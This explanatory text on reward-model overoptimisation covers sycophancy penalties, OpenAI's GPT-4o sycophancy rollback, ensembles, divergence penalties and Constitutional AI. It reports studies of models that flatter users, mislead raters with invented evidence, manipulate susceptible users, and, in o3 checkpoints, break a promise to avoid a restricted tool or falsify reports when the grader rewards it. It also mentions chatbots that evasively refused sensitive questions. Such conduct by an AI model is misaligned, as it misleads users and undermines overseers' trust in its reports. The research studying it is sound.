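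Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected the user on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models tested and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour by applying best-of-n to a different language model, one with only supervised fine-tuning. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it had favoured correction. A version of the same language model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts.

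The best-of-n result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on the measured scores. The 30% to 40% figure is less reliable. The two instructions may have changed the responses' tone as well as their agreement with the user, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how positive the responses sounded. Some prompts didn't involve a mistake. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The researchers also used small, fairly old reward models, partly because these had learned from human comparisons and took little compute to run.

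### A penalty for agreement

Developers could correct the comparisons, but it is hard to stop people liking agreement. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty for a prompt is

β × ln(m_agree / m_correct)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, with β at 1, it is 1 × ln 2.72, or one point. This cancels the one-point advantage, so after training 30% of responses still agree with the user, as they did before.

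Of the many penalties that would stop sycophancy from rising, this one changes the trained model least. It leads to the main model with the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would produce, among all those that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model does. Relative probabilities within each group of responses are the same as under ordinary training, so the main model can still learn to write clearer corrections. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was already in the reference model.

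Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps average sycophancy from rising across a collection of prompts. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Shapira and colleagues derived their own version mathematically and leave open how much of the benefit of ordinary training it would preserve in practice.

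The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement. The detector could be another language model or a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. But a response can support a false belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. If the detector misses such responses, training can reduce the penalty by making agreement subtler. Developers also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs, because a penalty applied to every prompt would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

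### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions two days later to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

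The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, each with its own weight. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

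An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the thumbs-up signal scores it two points above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal has 10%, the flattering answer is 0.7 points behind overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40% while the scores stay the same, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead. With β at 0.1, ordinary training would make flattery about 1,100 times less likely relative to frankness in the first case and about seven times more likely in the second.

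OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

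The user trial was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' choices between responses, and the new reward signal trained the model to earn the same kind of approval. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in the trial. A useful check needs to measure something the reward doesn't, such as how often the chatbot agrees with statements known to be false.

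OpenAI's account is also limited as evidence about causes, because the company didn't publish the weights or separate results for each change. It said that each change may have contributed. It promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch.

Developers have since reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested models on competition math problems altered to make false claims, and the best model accepted the false claim 29% of the time.

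### Answers that persuade without being right

A checker who knows the right answer can easily notice when a model agrees with a user's mistake. Training can also make wrong answers harder for people to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by applying ordinary RLHF to language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known answers.

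After training, the models persuaded people more often but didn't solve the tasks more accurately. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but false arguments. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people ran.

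Training can produce misleading answers even when nobody intends it. If raters approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued, the reward model learns to give good arguments high scores, and the main model can then raise its score by improving its arguments without improving its answers. Collecting new comparisons won't necessarily help, because the same raters will make more mistakes when they judge the more persuasive answers. Raters' time limits probably matter a great deal, though, because a person with an hour and the right tools would catch errors that someone with five minutes would miss.

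In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Such a change would barely show in an average over all users. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF made models more likely to make claims without regard for the truth, including true but misleading ones.

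### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can become sycophantic without any information about reward models, because training can make agreement more common when agreeing responses score well. But language models learn a good deal about how developers train and test them, and a model could also learn to work out what will score well and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information stored in the model that affects what it does.

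Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks a high score and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Asking the model, or telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards, is not conclusive either, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the testers hope for.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which a grader gives higher marks to one programming style and users prefer the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style favored by the grader in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over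 the user's.

The documents must describe a grader and a user with conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that started using the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please the user. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one to please each of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

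They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. This training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

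In the most worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
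|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when its documents indicated that honesty scored well, so a test of honesty alone could have made it look safer than the early version. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid a bad outcome.

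These results concern one training run and a narrow set of tasks, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. The synthetic documents may also have affected behaviour in ways the researchers didn't intend. For example, both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

One attempted replication failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect didn't appear. This was a small course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. It suggests that reinforcement learning of this kind won't always measurably increase reward-seeking.

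### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward can succeed in almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a mathematical framework for such claims, which aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, which works through a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

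A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, and each step makes a strategy that earned a reward 1% more common relative to the alternatives. At the start, a trick that works in only one type of task is 1,000 times more common in that type of task than reward-seeking, which works in every type. If all 1,000 steps use the same type of task, the trick and reward-seeking grow equally, so the trick remains 1,000 times more common. If the steps are split evenly between two types, each with its own trick, each trick grows for only 500 steps while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000, and each trick ends up about seven times more common than reward-seeking. With 100 types, each trick grows for only ten steps, and reward-seeking ends up about 19 times more common than any of them.

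In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough task variety could make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it was very rare at the start. The worked example assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as the narrow strategies. Like reward-seeking, doing the task as the developers intended works across all the tasks, so variety should favour it too. Reward-seeking has the advantage where the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict.

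When optimisation is light, sycophantic agreement rises by approximately the covariance between agreement and score (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by β. In evolutionary biology, the Price equation uses the same idea to describe how a trait spreads when it accompanies reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this equation on a language model that was learning to solve school mathematics problems and was rewarded only for correct answers.

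The experiment tracked features of the model's internal activity at its twelfth layer and allowed training to change only later layers. A given text therefore always produced the same feature values, and the average values could change only if the model wrote different texts. The Price equation accurately described how these averages changed. Training can spread a trait that the reward never measures if high-scoring responses tend to have that trait. Agreement with the user can spread in the same way if a reward model scores agreeable answers higher for some other reason, such as their warmth.

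### Learned judges and automatic tests

An AI system can raise its score without doing what developers want, either by writing what a reward model scores highly or by cheating an automatic test, but the two exploit different weaknesses. A program that checks code can accept a solution that skips the difficult tests. The developers wrote that check badly, and they can often fix it once they notice. A reward model that scores flattery highly, however, may be predicting its raters' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues attribute bias in an automatic check to a faulty specification, and bias in a reward model to the preferences in its data.

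A model can also cheat without seeking reward. It might have learned to skip difficult tests as a habit, without reasoning about scores. And a reward-seeking model will behave well if it expects good behaviour to score well. But cheating and reward-seeking often go together. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average difference in its programming style between the two sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

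In the o3 experiments, the documents described an automatic code grader and the training run focused on capabilities, so the experiments don't show that training against a reward model built from human comparisons causes reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and suggest that a chatbot trained on human preferences might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation.

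The closest evidence they cite comes from Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer and found that it then behaved in line with those preferences. This shows that a model can act on such information when researchers supply it, but not whether a model would discover a reward model's preferences during ordinary training and pursue them. A test would have to separate what the reward model prefers from what the user wants, which is difficult because a reward model's scores are predictions of what people like. Højmark and colleagues' method could do this with one set of documents in which the reward model favours agreement while users want correction, and a second set in which these preferences are reversed.

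## Ways to limit overoptimisation

A main model that flatters users, pads its answers or misleads has learned to give responses that its reward model overrates. Developers can't remove all of the reward model's errors in advance, but they can make them harder to exploit, correct some during training, or stop training before the errors do much damage.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. An ensemble helps if its models make different mistakes, because a response that one model scores too highly will then get lower scores from the others. Developers can combine the scores by taking the mean or the minimum. They can also take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, usually the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight. The table shows an invented example with three reward models and a weight of 0.5.

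| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| Excellent answer that one model undervalues | 3.0, 3.1, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model scores far too high above the sound answer, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both correct this, but the minimum also ranks the excellent answer below the sound one, because a single model scores it too low. All three methods rank the last answer highest, since the models overrate it by similar amounts and there is no disagreement to penalise.

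Taking the minimum score across several reward models also requires their scores to be on a common scale. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt five points higher than the others do, and the minimum would never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

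Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods with ensembles of five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped a random 25%.

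The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. When the labels were clean, ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than that of the average single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. Gold reward never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalising disagreement, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

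With PPO, taking the minimum reward and penalising disagreement each reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a β of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, which also limited the improvement in gold reward. Four or five reward models seemed to be enough, as the fifth usually added little.

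Randomly flipped labels are probably an easy test for an ensemble. They follow no pattern, so each reward model is likely to fit them differently, whereas people's mistakes often do follow a pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For each task and size, the 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

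Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. With best-of-n on summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters beat those of the supervised model 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, quality still fell in many runs with single reward models, but only rarely with the ensembles from five pretraining runs.

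Even in these ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the chatbot comparisons, about 8% of responses contained lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. After training against an ensemble, about half of the main model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the researchers instead trained for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

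Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline responses but can all make the same mistake about responses far from the training data. In the earlier example of answers that keep getting longer, every member would learn from the same data that longer is better, so all of them would overrate the longest answers.

Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less. In some, the ensemble members share most of one network. In others, developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. These variants normally start from a single pretrained model, so they lack the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most.

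### Staying close to familiar responses

The KL penalty keeps the main model close to responses that the reward model can judge, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it worked much like stopping early. Another measure of distance, chi-squared divergence, penalises large changes far more heavily:

χ² = Σ p_main × (p_main / p_ref − 1)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus 1. A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second. In the heavy-tailed example based on the work of Kwa and colleagues, K is only about 0.013 nats, but χ² is about 1,000.

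Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that limiting chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference model's responses. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward on those responses, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Suppose training has raised the proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations, with χ² at 1. If ρ is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, the guaranteed gain is only 0.07. Further optimisation can make the bound negative, so that improvement is possible but no longer guaranteed. To use the bound, developers need to estimate ρ, which requires some measure of true quality.

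The researchers tested this on a language model, using a larger reward model as the gold reward.

| Training | Median gold reward | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using either penalty made a very large difference. The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was small, at 0.13, which is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table shows each penalty's result at the weight that gave the highest gold reward. Developers can't choose the weight this way without a measure of true quality.

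The choice of what to measure may matter more for AI agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program could keep its insulin doses close to the reference program's at each step and still let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by penalising changes in how often the program reached each situation. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt.

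Best-of-n needs a different safeguard because its only setting is n. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score from a reward model that is otherwise accurate. Best-of-10 has about a 1% chance of drawing such a response, best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance, and best-of-10,000 is almost certain to. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that the potential loss from such errors grows roughly in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses.

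They propose pessimistic selection, which aims for the main model that is ideal under a chi-squared penalty. Each response's probability is

p_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c) / γ)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program draws n responses, estimates c from their scores, and then accepts a response at random, with a probability that rises in a straight line with its score.

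A linear multiplier favours high-scoring responses much less than the exponential multiplier that comes with a KL penalty. Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0. With β at 1, the ideal main model under a KL penalty gives the high-scoring response 96% of the time, while pessimistic selection with γ at 1 gives it 1.1% of the time. The lower rate is better if the score is a mistake, but pessimistic selection would choose the response just as rarely if it deserved its high score.

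Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic selection with a small language model on school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and 8,192 responses to choose from, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with the language model's ordinary answers, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, slightly more than the 12.0% and 12.4% from pessimistic selection. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison used the best value of γ but a fixed n, so a well-chosen smaller n might have narrowed the gap. Pessimistic selection seems most useful when developers have a weak reward model and don't know how many samples are too many.

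### Collecting new comparisons

Raters can also help correct a reward model's errors by comparing responses that score too highly because of them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. They trained the best main model they could, had raters compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They then used all the comparisons to train new reward models and main models, and repeated the process.

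To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained two main models with 52 billion parameters using the same settings. One learned from about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other learned from the same number, split evenly between original comparisons, comparisons of responses selected by best-of-n, and comparisons of responses from models already trained with RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the second model.

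New comparisons become harder to learn from as responses improve. The team's final reward model matched raters' choices in 74% of the original comparisons but only 67% of those between the trained models' responses. Training also makes responses less varied, which gives raters less to choose between. The team therefore collected responses from several versions of the main model at once. Raters would need about 500 hours to make 15,000 new comparisons at two minutes each.

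Raters also have to be asked the right question when new labels are collected. At an earlier stage, the team's chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When raters tried to provoke harmful behaviour, their task had been to pick the more harmful of two responses. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but even more of them wouldn't have taught it what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like.

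In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle four times, using a gold reward model in place of raters. The reward models became more robust with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training on all the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample from each round, although training the reward model then took more computation each time.

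Developers also have to decide which main model to start each round from. Restarting from the supervised model was reliable but discarded the progress from earlier rounds. Main models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. These experiments used very small models and labels without human error, so they provide little evidence about how many rounds would be worth paying raters for.

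### Changing the score

Developers can also alter the score before training uses it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing r with

sigmoid(r − r_reference)

where r_reference is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Averaging over several reference responses makes the result more stable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new reward is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. It can never exceed 1, so very high scores bring little extra reward. Going from level with the reference to one point ahead raises the reward by 0.23, while going from five points ahead to six raises it by only 0.004.

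Reshaping the rewards can change which behaviour training favours. In an earlier example, one way of answering always scored 2, while another scored 5 or 0 equally often and had the higher average. If the reference response scores 0, the reshaped rewards average 0.88 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so training now favours the reliable one. But reshaping leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it doesn't affect best-of-n. It also does little to stop the main model from collecting a small unearned bonus, such as the one for jargon, on every response.

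Developers can correct for such bonuses when they know about them. If a reward model adds 0.2 points for every hundred words regardless of what they contain, developers can subtract the same amount. The right amount is hard to find, because longer answers often do contain more information, and too large a correction would teach the main model to leave things out. Wolf and colleagues point to work that separates the part of the score related to length from the part related to content. Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement that follows the same principle.

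Training on counterexamples changes the reward model itself. Suppose 1,000 comparisons each contain one response with jargon and one without, and the response with jargon wins 544 of them. Adding 88 comparisons in which jargon loses brings its win rate down to 50%, so training no longer pushes the reward model to favour jargon when everything else is equal. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used this approach against five biases, disagreement between reward models and people fell, but most of it remained. Developers can write counterexamples only for biases they already know about.

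### Deciding when to stop

Developers can also stop training once quality levels off, provided they have a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise, such as the score from a second reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other as a check. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes how gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

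Eisenstein and colleagues think this kind of check understates the problem, because both reward models came from language models pretrained on the same data. Their results support this: a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles detected less overoptimisation than a separate language model that had never seen those comparisons. The check also becomes less independent if developers keep adjusting their training to improve its result, although choosing among a few saved versions of the main model exploits the check's errors far less than training against it would.

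People provide a more independent check, but they must make many judgements to detect a small change. For each version tested, distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 comparisons, or about 13 hours of work at two minutes each. Developers could use a separate reward model to find roughly where quality peaks, then ask people to judge only a few versions around that point.

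A formula from Aouad and colleagues also gives a rough guide to how much optimisation is useful, based on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. But they haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a main model.

### Errors that raters and reward models share

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers with precise but invented details because they can't tell the details are false. Every reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers higher. The models in an ensemble will give these answers similar scores, so penalising disagreement will have almost no effect. The answers will also appear to improve when judged by a reward model trained on held-out comparisons, or by new raters who make the same mistake. Collecting more comparisons will only make the reward model learn this preference more accurately.

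Distance penalties and early stopping can limit how much training amplifies this error, but they also hold back real improvements. Neither these methods nor reshaping the score can reveal the error, and nobody can write a correction or counterexample for an unnoticed bias. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that when developers update the main model and its evaluator in turn, the two often end up sharing blind spots instead of losing them. Finding such an error requires information the raters didn't have, such as a known correct answer, or the time to check each detail against its source.

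## AI labels guided by written principles

Hiring more raters doesn't correct a mistake they share, so some developers use AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the comparisons or scores that would otherwise come from people. In the best-known version, the model judges by a constitution, a written set of principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced this version.

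Bai and colleagues most wanted to fix a problem that came from human labels. Anthropic's earlier chatbots often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, because raters had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would decline such requests and explain why. They also wanted training goals that people could read, since nobody can summarise what raters rewarded across tens of thousands of separate choices.

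### Criticising and revising

The first stage starts with a chatbot that was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness and will help with almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends a made-up app. The chatbot then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and its new answer advises against getting into the neighbour's wifi.

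Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the criticism and one for the revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each revision. They generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts to try to provoke harmful answers, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

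The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. One criticism of an answer about shoplifting was that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children. With the largest models, revising without a criticism worked about as well as revising with one. The researchers kept the criticisms because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but a good revision after an inaccurate criticism suggests that the two aren't closely connected.

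This stage makes the later reinforcement learning easier, because a chatbot that rarely declines requests would take a long time to learn to decline them from scores alone.

### From a verdict to a soft label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt. An AI judge, usually a pretrained language model, receives the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. Under one of these principles, the judge should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The input ends just before the answer, and the label comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to (A) and (B).

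Suppose the judge gives (A) a probability of 42% and (B) a probability of 18%, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing each by their total of 60% gives 0.7 and 0.3. This is a soft label, whereas a rater's choice is a hard label of 1 and 0. If q is the label for A, the loss for the comparison is

−q × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

When q is 1, this is the ordinary loss. Suppose q is 0.7 and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, as in the earlier example, so it predicts a 73% chance that A wins. The loss is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31, or about 0.61. Training changes the scores in proportion to q minus the predicted probability, which is 0.70 − 0.73 = −0.03. With a step size of 0.1, A's score falls by 0.003 and B's rises by 0.003. If a rater had chosen A, A's score would have risen by 0.027. The soft label favours A but still narrows the gap, because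 the reward model was already more confident in A than the judge was. With repeated training on this label, the gap settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whereas a hard label would keep widening it.

The judge's soft label of 0.7 has the same average effect as ten raters who split seven to three, but it reflects one language model's confidence in its answer rather than disagreement among people. Bai and colleagues checked these confidence levels on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked, and found them reasonably accurate. Training with soft labels gave much better results than rounding each label to 1 or 0.

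Drawing a principle at random for each comparison averages the labels across principles, much as combining ratings averages them across raters. Suppose response A follows three principles and breaks a fourth, and the judge's label for A is 0.9 under each of the first three and 0.1 under the fourth. Over many similar comparisons the average label is 0.7, so the reward model scores A 0.85 points higher than the other response. The score doesn't show which principle A breaks, or how badly.

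Finally, the researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. People still supplied more than 40% of the labels, as well as the principles and many of the prompts.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made larger models significantly more accurate on the 438 test comparisons, and averaging the results of five attempts helped a little more.

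However, reasoning makes the soft labels less informative. By the end of its reasoning, the judge has usually said which response is better, so the probability of that answer is close to 100%. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of ln 99, or about 4.6 points, whether the other response was dangerous or only slightly brusque. Chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme responses.

The researchers solved this by lowering probabilities above 60% to 60% and raising those below 40% to 40%. This worked better than limits of 20% and 80%. A label of 60% calls for a gap of only 0.41 points between the two responses' scores. But most comparisons then had the same label strength, so the labels contained very little information about how much better one response was than the other.

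### What raters thought of the results

Raters then talked to two chatbots at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 saved versions of the models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They found the chatbots trained with AI labels more harmless than those trained with human harmlessness labels, and not much less helpful. The version whose judge reasoned first was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose judge didn't.

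This comparison of AI and human judgement was unfair because the raters in the final test had a new instruction to prefer the reply that engaged with the question if two replies were equally harmless. The raters who supplied the human training labels had no such instruction, and their choices probably favoured evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have done much better. A separate test measured only harm, using a model that predicted raters' marks from 0 to 4. By that measure, chatbots trained with either kind of harmlessness label became less harmful during training.

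### A different judge, the same objective

Bai and colleagues write that once the labels exist, the rest of the process is "exactly the same as RLHF".

The reward model minimises the average of the loss above over M comparisons, where q is 1 or 0 if it comes from a rater and usually something in between if it comes from an AI judge. The main model then maximises average r − β × K. The label q appears in the first calculation but not in the second. With enough data, and labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap r(A) − r(B) settles at ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is now the average label for pairs of that kind. Substituting this gap into the formula for the ideal main model gives

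p_ideal(A) / p_ideal(B) = (p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)) × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Replacing the raters with an AI judge changes q but not the objective, so the exponent 1/β still turns small preferences into large changes in behaviour. Suppose raters choose a reassuring reply over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, while the AI judge's average label for the reassuring reply is 0.65. With β at 0.1, training on the raters' labels multiplies the odds of the reassuring reply over the plain one by about 7, and training on the judge's labels multiplies them by about 490. If the judge's average label were 0.5, the odds would not change.

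Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing a human's probability of preferring a response with an AI model's. The main questions they identify are how closely the two probabilities match and how any bias in the AI model's probability affects later training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, likewise writes that AI feedback changes the source of the labels but not the objective, and adds that the resulting preferences no longer trace back to a sample of people.

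The argument applies only to the second stage of Constitutional AI. The first stage changes the reference model, p_ref, by training it to imitate revised answers, and doesn't use a score.

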